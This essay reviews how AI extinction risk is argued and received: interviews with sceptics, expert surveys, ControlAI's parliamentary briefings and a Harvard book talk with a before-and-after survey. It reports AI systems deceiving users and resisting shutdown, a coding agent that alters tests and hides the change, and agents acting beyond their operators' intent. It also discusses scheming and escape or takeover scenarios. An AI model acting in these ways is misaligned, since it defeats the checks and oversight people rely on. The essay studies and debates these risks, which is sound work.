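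### Sceptics who already knew the argument

For *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety* (2022), Lukas Trötzmüller interviewed 22 people in the effective altruism movement who either denied that AGI could plausibly cause extinction without a malicious user or thought the movement overrated AI safety. While 55% didn't work with AI at all, 90% had spent at least ten hours reading, thinking or talking about AI safety. He didn't count how often each objection came up, so his list shows which objections they raised but not how common each one was.

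Many interviewees doubted that AGI was near. A translator said people had been predicting the end of the profession for decades, yet machine translations still needed correcting. Another interviewee argued that systems such as GPT-3 only captured statistical relationships. Intelligence might require that, they said, but it also required something nobody had identified, so progress on the statistics was no evidence that AGI was getting closer. They conceded that this might look like moving the goalposts. Others thought scientists would have to understand the brain before they could build AGI.

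A second group of objections concerned what intelligence can achieve. One person doubted that a superintelligence could steer the world, comparing the world to the weather, which forecasters can't predict far ahead however good their models are. Another didn't see how an AI without a body could destroy a desk. When Trötzmüller asked whether it could hire someone over the internet, the interviewee replied that people would find out.

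Some interviewees assumed that a company would always examine an AI's solution before carrying it out, or that someone could simply switch the system off. Others would give it a core directive not to gather resources. That idea overlooks the step about training, which reflects their lack of technical background. The researchers Gates interviewed made a similar claim, that nobody would choose a dangerous objective. Theirs was more defensible, because developers do at least choose what training rewards.

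Some of Trötzmüller's sceptics distrusted the people giving the warning. They saw a cult around Eliezer Yudkowsky, or noted that AI researchers gain status and funding by declaring their own subject the most important in the world. One asked why nobody was discussing a total ban on AI development if the danger was so great. Several wanted evidence, including examples of AI systems that had already gone wrong, instead of analogies.

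Trötzmüller took this as a sign that people want better explanations, and thought some of the objections had convincing answers that his interviewees had never come across. He may be right about the directive. But he had studied AI safety for about 150 hours and already believed in the danger, so others might not find the same answers convincing.

### A survey with four short readings

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested whether doubters lack information that reading could supply. Field emailed 1,090 people with training or experience in machine learning, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and 111 responded. They rated nine statements about AI before and after reading a short passage. Field had derived the statements from the objections in 42 of Gates's transcripts.

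Survey software assigned one of four passages at random:

- "Myths and Moonshine" by Stuart Russell, a summary of the alignment problem.
- "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" by Bill Joy, an influential warning that is mostly about other technologies.
- *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a vivid scenario set in the near future.
- A WIRED article about blocking malicious uses of AI, which mentions neither AGI nor extinction and served as the comparison.

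In Field's experiment, opinions moved slightly towards concern, but no more than chance could explain, and the vivid scenario did about as well as the neutral article. Respondents rated Russell's passage the most convincing. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per passage if the groups were equal in size. A few minutes' reading is therefore unlikely to transform experts' views, but an experiment with groups that small could easily have missed a modest effect.

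A third of the experts surveyed knew at most the name of the alignment problem, and 63% knew at most the name of instrumental convergence. Only 21% knew a fair amount or more about instrumental convergence. (Field's abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, which doesn't match the detailed results.) Yet 51% agreed that advanced AI systems would spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control. Listeners can evidently accept the idea without knowing the term, so a speaker has little reason to teach them the term.

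Field suspects that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. Among experts who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than people), 15% agreed that people can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the other experts. But people who were already worried about AI may have been more likely to learn about the research. About 9% of the respondents were also safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship that funded the survey, and their answers would strengthen the pattern. The reading experiment tested more directly whether information changes minds, and found no clear sign that it does.

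Experts who expected AI to remain a tool without goals also tended to think that people could switch it off and that others overstate the risks. Answering one of these objections may therefore do little, because the listener can raise another based on the same general picture of AI. At least a fifth of the experts must have agreed with both sides, since 77% said technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% said people generally overstate those risks.

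### Sorting the objections by step

The questions differed across the three collections, but the objections fit the four-step argument fairly well. Field's percentages roughly indicate how common some of these objections are among experts.

| Part of the argument | Typical objection | Agreement in Field's survey |
|---|---|---|
| Companies are building very capable AI | AGI is too far off to worry about | 42% |
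| Developers train AI systems | Engineers can write in a rule against bad behaviour | Not asked |
| A trained system may pursue unintended aims | AI will be a tool without goals of its own | 37% |
| People may be unable to correct it | We can always turn it off | 35% |
| Outside the steps: priority | Misuse or another danger matters more | Not asked |
| Outside the steps: trust | The people warning us have something to gain | Not asked |

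Someone can hold several of these objections at once. The last two need a different kind of reply, since a person who thinks misuse is more urgent may accept every step of the argument.

### What later progress has changed

Progress since 2022 has weakened the claim that AGI is far off more than the sceptics' other claims. Systems trained on data can now do far more than Trötzmüller's interviewees thought possible, without a prior breakthrough in understanding the brain. Experts have also underestimated the pace of progress. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert on a forecasting panel expected the best AI system to score 14% on a hard programming benchmark in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarterly set of problems.

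Opinion among researchers seems to have shifted too, at least about whether AI could improve itself. Several of Trötzmüller's sceptics found this implausible. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and only two clearly dismissed the idea. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewers sought out people who worked on the subject or at leading companies, so their figures can't measure the change since Gates's interviews. Academics were more doubtful than company researchers, who see the newest systems first but whose employers benefit from high expectations.

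The objection has survived in a narrower form. In October 2026, a month after OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the famous Navier–Stokes problem, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman called AI's recent achievements impressive and accepted that many of the announced results were correct (*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, 2026). He still doubts that AGI is near. He argues that proving a theorem is different from inventing calculus, and that nobody can say what training objective would lead a system to make such an invention. He also thinks that human thought depends on having a body, and that improving parts of an AI system under human direction falls far short of self-sustaining improvement.

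This missing ingredient is very different from the translator's complaint about mistakes, and Klainerman may be right about it. But the risk argument requires systems that can plan and act well enough to escape correction, and a system might do that without inventing anything comparable to calculus. A speaker can therefore grant his point about concepts and go on to the next step.

Some objections about aims and control have also weakened. One of Trötzmüller's interviewees thought an AI could never learn to deceive people, because it would need millions of practice rounds with real humans. The experiment in which human feedback made systems more convincing but no more accurate is evidence against this. Another interviewee saw no reason for anyone to let an AI both devise a solution and carry it out, but people now use agents to do both. The demand for examples of AI going wrong is also easier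 to meet than it was in 2022.

It remains unclear whether people would catch a dangerous system in time, or how much power intelligence brings in an unpredictable world, and solving mathematical problems doesn't settle either question. David Duvenaud, a machine-learning researcher who already knew the safety arguments when Gates interviewed him, raised a difficulty with the off switch that has little to do with a machine's abilities. He feared that people might recognise the danger and still leave the systems running because turning them off would wreck the economy.

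AI progress hasn't weakened the objection about misuse, and may have strengthened it, since more capable systems are also more useful to criminals. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,260 researchers in mid-2024 and asked what one thing worried them most about AI. Malicious use came first with 11% and misuse second with 10%, while 3% named existential risk. Respondents could give only one main worry, so the other 97% didn't necessarily reject the argument about AGI. Many may have ranked it below something they could already see happening.

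## Briefing British lawmakers

ControlAI, a non-profit that wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, has been asking British lawmakers for a decision since 2024, whereas the researchers Gates interviewed had nothing to decide. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by Leticia García Martínez, describes the briefings she gave as a policy adviser for the group between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Her listeners came in roughly equal parts from the House of Commons, the House of Lords and the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Her sequel, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, covers 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026, 126 with parliamentarians and 14 with their staff alone.

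Both posts are first-hand reports by García Martínez, who had a campaign to promote. But unlike the advocates who wrote up talks with friends, García Martínez could count how many listeners acted publicly afterwards.

### An audience with little time

García Martínez estimates that 80 to 85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI. Most had used ChatGPT occasionally, for instance to help with a speech. Their staff knew slightly more, but hardly anyone in these offices has time to read up on AI. An MP typically has three to five staffers, many of them busy with constituents' problems, and some peers have none.

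That shortage of time probably helped ControlAI, because a 45-minute briefing was the quickest way for lawmakers to catch up. García Martínez began with those known to be interested in AI, then wrote to others without an introduction and followed up with those who hadn't answered. More agreed to meet than she expected. They liked being able to ask "silly questions", and several said technology companies often lobbied them about the benefits of AI but they seldom heard from anyone about the risks.

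She judges a briefing by whether parliamentarians sign the campaign's statement, introduce her to a colleague or offer to sponsor an event. She gives little weight to compliments, since parliamentarians are too polite to tell a visitor that she has wasted their time.

### The pitch

No two meetings were the same, but García Martínez sets out core arguments that a speaker could use in order. She advises keeping about 80% of a pitch constant and experimenting with the rest. Staffers are the best people to experiment on, because they ask more questions than their bosses and admit what they haven't understood.

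#### Starting with the signatures

García Martínez starts with the 2023 statement on extinction and hands lawmakers the list of people who signed it. A speaker who instead opens with "AI poses an extinction risk" will probably hear "How so?" and have to prove an enormous claim to someone who has no reason to trust her and hasn't heard any of the steps behind it. García Martínez explains who Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are and points out the heads of the leading AI companies. Lawmakers read down the page, sometimes remarking that even Bill Gates is on it. Some are uneasy that the people building the technology signed. She tells them she felt the same and asked herself what was driving the concern, which leads into the rest of the briefing.

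So far she has claimed only that these people signed, which nobody can dispute. A lawmaker who finds the danger absurd now has to explain why they signed. When some suggest that company heads are hyping their products, she points to independent scientists and to employees who were willing to give up money to speak out. She introduces loss of control the same way, by citing Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, who said in 2025 that it would be catastrophic.

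This is a fair way to begin with people who can't check the technical claims and who rely on experts for most other subjects. But it leaves out experts, such as Yann LeCun, who think the danger is negligible. A lawmaker who accepts the risk because of one list of names may stop believing in it when a lobbyist produces another, so the rest of the pitch has to explain why AGI could be dangerous.

#### Bridges, drugs and aircraft

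García Martínez then compares AI with industries in which companies have to demonstrate safety before they go ahead. She lays the argument out as two premises and a conclusion:

1. AI is comparable to other high-risk sectors.
2. High-risk sectors have to meet strict safety standards.
3. Therefore, AI should have to meet strict safety standards.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to argue either that existing standards are excessive or that AI is too different for the comparison to hold. The lawmaker can use three examples. Bridge builders must show that a bridge can bear several times its maximum expected load. Drug companies must test a new medicine in several phases before a regulator approves it. Aircraft makers must stress-test every component, and a regulator certifies the plane before it carries passengers.

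Lawmakers usually understood the point, but discussion of an example can take up too much of the meeting. A lawmaker who knows a lot about drug approval may want to talk about that instead of AGI risk. García Martínez doesn't mind when there is time, but there seldom is in a 45-minute meeting.

The weaker premise is that AI is comparable. Engineers know what load to test a bridge for, but there is no agreed test for whether a very capable AI system will stay under human control. A sceptic could conclude that it is too early to write standards, but an advocate could reply that a company shouldn't be building a product it can't show is safe.

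The analogy also has little to do with extinction. A lawmaker can accept all of it out of concern about fraud or bad medical advice, which may be one reason it is well received. It may also have needed little explaining, since 87% of the British public supported making developers prove that their systems are safe before release in a ControlAI poll with YouGov.

#### "Grown, not built"

García Martínez uses this phrase to introduce training. To show how little anyone understands the result, she quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who guessed that people may understand about 3% of how these systems work.

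In comments on LessWrong, where she posts as leticiagarcia (2025), she explains that she uses the phrase because some lawmakers assume an engineer must have programmed whatever an AI system does. If that were true, a dangerous system would be the result of one company's bad decision, and the remedy would be to make the company reverse it. Parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that when AI systems deceived their users or resisted shutdown, no engineer had programmed them to.

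She waits until after this to bring up scheming, in which an AI system covertly works against what its developers intended. Lawmakers who haven't heard about training would have no idea why anyone would make such a system. She recommends a video of under two minutes about experiments by Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for scheming.

She also chose the phrase because lawmakers can repeat it. Constituents and journalists will ask them why they support the campaign, and they need a better answer than that they heard a persuasive pitch. The phrase exaggerates, though, because engineers design the network and choose what to reward. "Grown" may also suggest something alive, which could reinforce a listener's suspicion that the argument depends on machines being conscious.

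#### Tools and agents

The next point is that companies are developing agents as well as tools, and are spending billions to make AI systems more autonomous while understanding of them lags. In early 2025 this was partly a forecast, and Kyle spoke only of "glimmers" of agents that could act on their own.

Speakers can now cite actual incidents and quote a minister describing them. In September 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told the Commons about several cases over the summer in which AI agents had taken consequential actions beyond what their operators intended (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's own AI Security Institute had each reported incidents.

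#### A clear request

The briefing ends by asking lawmakers to support a short public statement. The statement opens with the experts' warning about extinction. It then praises specialised AI for helping growth, science and public services, but warns that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security. It closes by calling on the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

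The request also helps the listener. Halfway through one explanation, a parliamentarian stopped García Martínez and asked, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" The parliamentarian said a person could go home fully aware of the danger and still not know what to do. Lawmakers are used to problems such as a poor bus service, where they know whom to press. A backbencher can't do much about superintelligence alone, so García Martínez now mentions practical steps earlier in the meeting, before the scale of the problem becomes discouraging. Supporters have since asked ministers questions, spoken in debates and proposed changes to bills.

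### The same message for every party

Meetings with Labour and Conservative politicians differed less than García Martínez had expected. A lawmaker's background mattered more than party, for example training in computer science, earlier work on a related law or a child working in technology. ControlAI described the problem, the solutions and its request in the same terms to everyone. The main adjustment was to tell Labour politicians that "you" had promised regulation and Conservatives that "the government" had.

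She makes it a rule to keep her claims and requests the same for every listener, though she chooses the explanations and examples that seem most likely to make sense to each one. An advocate who changes the message to please one listener loses that person's trust once the inconsistency comes out, which it probably will in a parliament, where colleagues talk to each other.

The conversation was consistent across parties, but it changed over time. By 2026 García Martínez was writing that ControlAI could talk to lawmakers more directly about prohibiting superintelligence as they came to understand the issue. The group hadn't hidden this aim, since in 2025 she had already listed the development of superintelligence among the things a regulator should be able to prohibit. But the campaign statement asks only for binding regulation, so lawmakers who signed it agreed to less than ControlAI wanted,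 and their signatures don't show that they support a ban.

### Where meetings stalled

Some lawmakers and staffers had used chatbots and weren't impressed. Others got stuck on unstated beliefs, which García Martínez recommends asking about whenever someone says only "that won't happen".

One parliamentarian believed that if a company were developing an AI system with unacceptable risks, its board would stop it, because that is what boards are for. One suggested reply is to ask whether boards always work perfectly. Few people would claim they do, but someone can admit that boards sometimes fail and still expect them to act when the stakes are this high. The speaker also needs to give a reason to expect a board to fail in this case, such as the fear of falling behind a rival.

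Other lawmakers accepted the danger but thought governments were helpless. They doubted that governments that can't even get videos of suicides off the internet could manage something this powerful. García Martínez agrees with the comparison but sees it as a reason to act before a technology is released, because nobody can uninvent it afterwards. That is a good argument for acting early, but it doesn't answer someone who doubts that the government could do it at all. For that person, a specific next step is probably more useful.

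A third obstacle was the belief that a system must be conscious or evil to scheme. She replies that a system could correctly work out that the strategy its developers intended isn't the best way to reach its own long-term goals. She sometimes says this before anyone raises the point. The reply only works on someone who accepts that a machine can have goals, and 37% of the experts in Field's survey expected AI to remain a tool without goals. This is another reason to explain training first.

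China also came up, and García Martínez answers that racing to develop a technology nobody understands is neither desirable nor inevitable. A lawmaker might well agree that the race is undesirable but still doubt that Britain could stop it.

### Who signed

When ControlAI first showed its statement to several MPs and staffers, they all predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". García Martínez sometimes believed them, but the group kept the word because she thought it accurately reported what the experts had said. By mid-May 2025, about one in three of the lawmakers she had met supported the campaign.

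The failed prediction fits Kalla's finding that political professionals are no better than the public at guessing which messages persuade. The outcome also contrasts with PauseAI's warning that mentioning extinction at the start can put people off. But PauseAI was advising volunteers who have a few seconds with a passer-by, whereas ControlAI had a seated listener and a page of famous names. Nobody tried a version without the word "extinction", so a milder statement might have attracted more signatures or fewer.

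Later totals come from ControlAI and its allies. Andrea (2026) posted a summary of ControlAI's results, and lgonza and a co-author evaluated its work in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. Both evaluators belong to Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped to found. They disclosed this conflict of interest and let ControlAI comment on a draft.

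| Date | UK supporters | Briefings or meetings reported | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-May 2025 | About one in three of the lawmakers she had met | Over 70 lawmakers | García Martínez |
| January 2026 | Over 110 | Over 200 parliamentarians, not all British | Andrea |
| February 2026 | Over 100 | 126 introductory briefings with parliamentarians | García Martínez |
| 5 May 2026 | 125 | Over 160 meetings | lgonza |

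Of the 125 lawmakers, 93 sat at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. At the end of July, Fortune (2026) still put the total at more than 125.

García Martínez says the first ten or so supporters were the hardest to get, the next thirty or forty came steadily, and after that support began to spread by itself. The later totals don't show continued acceleration. The campaign passed 100 supporters in December 2025. If about two dozen lawmakers had signed by mid-May 2025, roughly eleven a month joined between then and December, and only about five a month from December to May 2026. ControlAI may have already reached most of the sympathetic lawmakers by December, or it may have spent more of its time on debates and amendments after that.

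#### Why signatures divided by meetings is not a conversion rate

The success rate of the briefings can't be found by dividing 125 signatures by 160 meetings, which gives 78%, because some lawmakers signed without a meeting or before theirs began. Some meetings were follow-ups, and others were with staff, who weren't being asked to sign. A lawmaker may also sign months after a meeting, so the success rate for past briefings can still rise.

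ControlAI's summary could lead readers to a similar mistake because it lists over 200 parliamentarians and over 110 British supporters in the same sentence. The 200 include lawmakers in other countries, and ControlAI's figure for Britain alone is over 150.

lgonza reports a better figure of about 48.5%, which covers only lawmakers who met ControlAI before they supported the campaign. It also indicates how many signatures the meetings can't explain. Even if all 160 meetings had been with different lawmakers who hadn't yet signed, 48.5% would yield about 78 supporters. That leaves nearly 50 who signed in some other way, unless several lawmakers often attended the same meeting. The evaluators attribute only five to ten signatures to constituents' emails alone, so most of the remainder may have come through colleagues or ControlAI's own messages.

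The 48.5% is the share of people who signed after agreeing to a meeting. Some of them might have signed if ControlAI had just sent them the statement, so even this figure doesn't measure how persuasive a briefing is.

### Other reasons to sign

Lawmakers chose whether to meet ControlAI, and those who accepted were probably more open to its argument than those who ignored its emails. ControlAI hasn't published how many lawmakers it invited. The 125 supporters were about 9% of UK parliamentarians, and their response is weak evidence of how the rest would respond to a briefing.

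Lawmakers were also more willing to sign once others had. Early supporters took a risk by putting their names to an unfamiliar and alarming claim. Once 40 or 50 had signed, lawmakers could see colleagues they trusted on the list, and supporters were introducing García Martínez to others. ControlAI's success rate rose from about one in three to about one in two over this period. The pitch may have improved, but the longer list would probably have helped even if it hadn't.

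Constituents were writing in at the same time. ControlAI's summary reports more than 160,000 messages to lawmakers, including those in the United States, and the evaluation puts the British share at over 10,000 emails. Even when an email didn't produce a signature by itself, the MP who received it learned that some voters cared, and may have gone into the briefing already looking for a way to respond. García Martínez names two other influences. Sexualised deepfakes (fake images made with AI) had led some parliamentarians to doubt that existing law was adequate, and AI was becoming more visible in daily life.

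The evaluators compared ControlAI's campaign with eight other British campaigns. ControlAI recruited about 94 parliamentarians a year with roughly three full-time advisers. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, recruited about 45 a year. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on leaving the European Union, recruited 87 MPs in about 12 months with help from political insiders. ControlAI therefore looks fast for its size. But the campaigns asked for different things in different years, and recruitment rates don't show how much the explanation contributed, as opposed to persistence, colleagues or news.

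To tell whether the briefings changed lawmakers' views, someone would need to know what similar lawmakers did without one. The evaluators concede that some might have reached the same views anyway. They still call ControlAI the major contributor, because they found no comparable group of legislators elsewhere speaking out about extinction. That is some evidence, but Britain was also unusual in already having a government institute that tested advanced AI and a government that had promised binding rules. ControlAI's only staff member in Canada met about 100 lawmakers in around nine months, and the group's website, *Superintelligent AI*, lists more than 30 Canadian supporters. So the approach seems to work in more than one parliament, although Canada had no comparison group either. ControlAI could easily have created one by inviting lawmakers in random order and comparing those it had met with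 those still waiting.

### What a signature shows

García Martínez treats a public stance as a sign that lawmakers understand the issue, care about it and want others to know. A public stance is good evidence that they were willing to be seen supporting the campaign, which is risky for a politician. It is harder to tell whether they understood the argument, because nobody asked them to explain it back.

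The statement's wording adds to the uncertainty because it mentions extinction only as something experts have warned about. A lawmaker who thinks the experts are exaggerating could sign in good conscience if they agreed that superintelligence would endanger national security and that powerful AI needs regulation. Another might sign because they are worried about deepfakes.

One reader on LessWrong argued from the campaign's success that if a small group can get officials to act by frightening them, lobbyists with something pleasant to offer should be able to do even better. Someone replied that this makes lawmakers sound as if they follow whoever reaches them first. Nobody has tested how well lawmakers' support holds up after they hear from the other side, but the evaluators counted at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of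 2025.

Some supporters have done more than sign. The evaluation credits the briefings with 20 public statements about extinction risk. Des Browne (2026), a former defence secretary who has endorsed ControlAI, argued under his own name that no state has an interest in anyone building a technology that nobody can control. Giving his own reason, in terms that suit a defence expert, is stronger evidence of understanding than a signature.

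Parliamentary activity is harder to interpret because ControlAI often helps with it. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath thanked the group for its support when he opened a House of Lords debate in January 2026 on an international moratorium (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In March, the Labour MP Alex Sobel and 11 co-sponsors proposed an amendment, which ControlAI helped draft, that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. These lawmakers were clearly willing to act, but it is difficult to judge how well they could have made the case without ControlAI.

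#### After the incidents of summer 2026

Events then gave lawmakers a reason for concern unrelated to briefings. The day after Narayan's statement about the summer's incidents, Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit artificial superintelligence. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports that ControlAI drafted the bill and that such bills very rarely become law. On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support it, as Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. Fifteen were former ministers. Their request went much further than the campaign statement, so it is better evidence that they took superintelligence seriously. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

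By the end of November the government was also talking about control. Burnham told a committee of MPs that humans must always keep control over AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office by May, but Burnham probably didn't need a campaign group to prompt him, because his government's own security institute had just reported an incident.

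The same uncertainty applies to the first debate on regulating advanced AI in the Commons chamber, which the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake was due to lead on 19 November. Speaking beforehand to Davies (2026, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*), Lake praised AI's benefits, then cited reports of AI systems hacking companies and breaching government systems, and a warning about superintelligence from an engineer who had recently left Anthropic. A lawmaker could have learned to make that case from one of García Martínez's briefings or from that summer's news.

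## A public lecture at Harvard

The hosts of a book talk at Harvard University on 11 March 2026 gave their audience the same survey before and after the event, whereas nobody recorded what the lawmakers who signed ControlAI's statement believed before they met García Martínez. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a physics lecturer at Harvard, then talked with him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed the survey both times. Kestin and Soares wrote up the results together.

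### What Soares argued

Soares began with a hypothetical in which mad scientists announce that they have been breeding very intelligent razor crabs and plan to put them in charge of factories and weapons. People might laugh, he said, but they should worry once the crabs make progress, and certainly before they win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He then showed news articles about AI models winning those medals, according to *Nate Soares makes the case against artificial superintelligence* (2026), a report in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech. The example covers the first two steps of the argument together, because a breeder can produce a capable animal without knowing how its brain works.

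Soares used birth control to illustrate unintended aims. Evolution gave people a sex drive, which led to children, but people with contraceptives can satisfy the drive without having any. Training likewise rewards a stand-in for what developers want, such as users' approval. His everyday example was a coding agent told to fix a program that fails its tests. Sometimes the agent changes the tests instead. If the user objects, it apologises profusely, and sometimes it changes the tests again and hides the change better.

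Soares then turned to a case in which ChatGPT allegedly drove a teenager to suicide, and after that to an imaginary AI that runs a social network and has to keep its users happy. The AI finds that artificial users are easier to please and ends up consuming the Sun's energy to make more of them. This example is as exotic as the paperclips that put off the newcomer to effective altruism, but Soares led up to it with a fault that many people in a university audience may have seen for themselves.

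In *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025), a podcast for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, he explained more fully to a lay host why such a system would kill people. He said the danger is indifference, because a superintelligent system would compete with people for resources whatever its goal. He compared it to builders, who don't hate ants but destroy their nests when they put up a skyscraper.

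In the same podcast he explained what he meant by "intelligence", a word that stalls many private conversations. He said it can mean what separates nerds from jocks or what separates humans from mice, and he meant the second. That kind of intelligence took people from the savannah to nuclear weapons. He also used the savannah example at Harvard, where he argued that an AI could build up its power in the same way but much faster, since the digital world is an easier place to start.

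Soares agrees that developers can learn from their failures, as they normally do, while AI systems are too weak to escape. But at some level of ability, an escaped system can't be brought back, so a method for controlling it has to work the first time. He therefore wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence by locking down the computing power it needs. At Harvard he pointed out that the book's title starts with "If". He said that stopping development would be easier than stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, because the chips come from such fragile supply chains, and that people could keep self-driving cars, medical AI and chatbots.

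### The counterarguments

One of Kestin's counterarguments was that AI systems learn from human writing and so may come to care about what people care about. This addresses the central point of the birth control comparison. Evolution couldn't make animals care directly about spreading their genes because they had no concept of it, whereas a model trained on human text has at least learned what people mean by kindness.

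In *If AIs are trained on human data*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares concede that human data makes a good outcome more likely but say it doesn't help much. They compare it to asking a million monkeys at typewriters for only the first act of *Hamlet* and correcting their typing errors, which improves the odds enormously and yet would never produce it. But monkeys type at random, and training on human writing doesn't pick an AI system's aims at random. The analogy doesn't show how far training pulls those aims towards human ones, which is what Kestin had asked.

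Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, takes a position between the two. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, he says the worry about strange, inhuman drives is serious, but he finds it less alarming than Yudkowsky and Soares do, especially for systems of intermediate ability, which could help people make later systems safe.

Soares also took a question about researchers who study what goes on inside AI models. He replied that they are progressing too slowly to keep up with new systems. MIRI's *The Problem* supports this by quoting researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind who say they still don't understand how these models work. However, the quotations date from June 2024, and a sceptic might expect AI itself to speed up the research.

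Jon Bateman, the podcast's host, asked why the authorities couldn't deal with an escaped AI that was hacking and making money as they deal with a cartel. A Harvard audience could easily have asked the same question. Soares said the authorities might well recover from an early escape. But he recalled that people used to assure him that nobody would ever let an advanced AI onto the internet. Developers connected their systems as soon as they could. He made the same point at Harvard, and it probably works well with lay people because they can check whether companies have been careful so far without having to judge what a superintelligence could do.

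### What the survey found

Respondents estimated how likely AI is to cause extinction or severe disempowerment if its development continues unimpeded. They also said how confident they were in their estimate and whether reducing the risk should be a global priority. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, while the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%.

Estimates rose most among people who had known little about the subject, by 12 points on average. They rose by 10 and 3 points in the next two groups, in order of increasing familiarity, and fell by 4 points among self-described experts.

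The groups differed in size, so the overall rise of about 6 points isn't a simple average of these changes. A mean rise of 6.4 points across 89 people is about 570 points in total. The ten experts fell by a combined 40 points, so everyone else must have risen by a combined 610 or so. Leaving out one person who had never heard of the subject, that is an average rise of nearly 8 points across 78 people. For groups that rose by 12, 10 and 3 points to produce that average, between 24 and 36 people must have been in the group that rose by 3. The other 42 to 54 were in the two groups less familiar with the subject, which accounted for over 500 of the 610 points.

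#### How the median could jump by 20 points

The median and the mean differ because people chose from a fixed set of answers. The table shows how this can happen, using invented counts for 89 people and answer options 20 points apart.

| Estimate | People before | People after |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 | 11 |
| 30% | 15 | 11 |
| 50% | 22 | 20 |
| 70% | 27 | 30 |
| 90% | 10 | 17 |
| **Mean** | **50.4%** | **57.0%** |
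| **Median** | **50%** | **70%** |

The median of 89 answers is the 45th from the bottom. Before the event, 52 of these imaginary people answer 50% or less, so the 45th answer is 50%. Afterwards only 42 do, and the 45th answer is 70%. The median rises by 20 points even though only 29 people move up by one answer and the other 60 don't move. If three fewer people had moved from 50% to 70%, the median wouldn't have changed, but the mean would still have risen to over 56%. The mean is therefore the better guide to how far the Harvard audience moved, since someone who heard only the median might think a typical attendee had become 20 points more worried.

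#### Confidence and priority

People also became more confident in their estimates, and those who did tended to raise their estimates too (a correlation of 0.29). Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. They may be right, but someone who wanted to please the speaker could also have raised both answers.

The share who agreed that the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, a difference of two or three people. Kestin and Soares report a statistically significant change in the priority ratings (p = 0.004). The question had a five-point scale, so most of the change probably came from people who already agreed and now agreed more strongly. Nobody had to weigh AI against other problems, so the answers are weak evidence of how prominent the risk is in people's minds.

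### Reasons for caution

The audience had chosen to attend. Harvard University's *Harvard Science Book Talk* (2026), the page announcing the event, stated that the race to build superhuman AI "has put us on the path to extinction". Tickets cost up to $31.88, though some were free, and a book signing followed, according to Harvard Square's *Nate Soares at the Harvard Science Center*. The starting median of 50% is ten times what AI researchers gave in the 2023 expert survey. It is also twice the median in *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, which covers 59 people at a meeting on existential risk in February 2026.

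Part of that difference arises because the two groups answered different questions. The AI safety leaders estimated the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, taking into account anything people might do to prevent it. The Harvard audience had to assume that nobody intervenes. Someone could therefore answer 70% to the Harvard question without thinking that catastrophe is more likely than not. If they also thought there was an even chance that governments would step in and remove most of the risk, their overall estimate would be about 35%.

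The estimates from Soares and MIRI also depend on the question. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% if governments don't respond aggressively and soon. Gioino (2026) reported in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* that in October 2026 Soares put the chance that humanity doesn't have ten years left above 50%. The MIRI figure is closer to what the Harvard survey asked, so the typical attendee still left with an estimate well below the speaker's.

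A more serious problem is that the survey, like most pre/post surveys, had no comparison group. Kestin and Soares could have checked whether answering twice affected the responses by randomly assigning half the audience to answer only afterwards. The audience's wish to please the speaker is harder to remove, particularly when both men on stage are also running the study. There is no sign that they misreported anything, but Soares wants the public to be more worried, and an outside researcher would have had less reason to interpret the results in his favor.

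Another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second. Some may have left for unrelated reasons, and others because they were unimpressed. If none of the 40 changed their minds, the average rise among everyone who answered the first survey would be about 4.4 points instead of 6.4. To cancel the rise entirely, the 40 would have had to lower their estimates by an average of 14 points. That seems unlikely, since few of the people who stayed lowered theirs, so the missing answers probably explain some of the measured rise, but not all of it.

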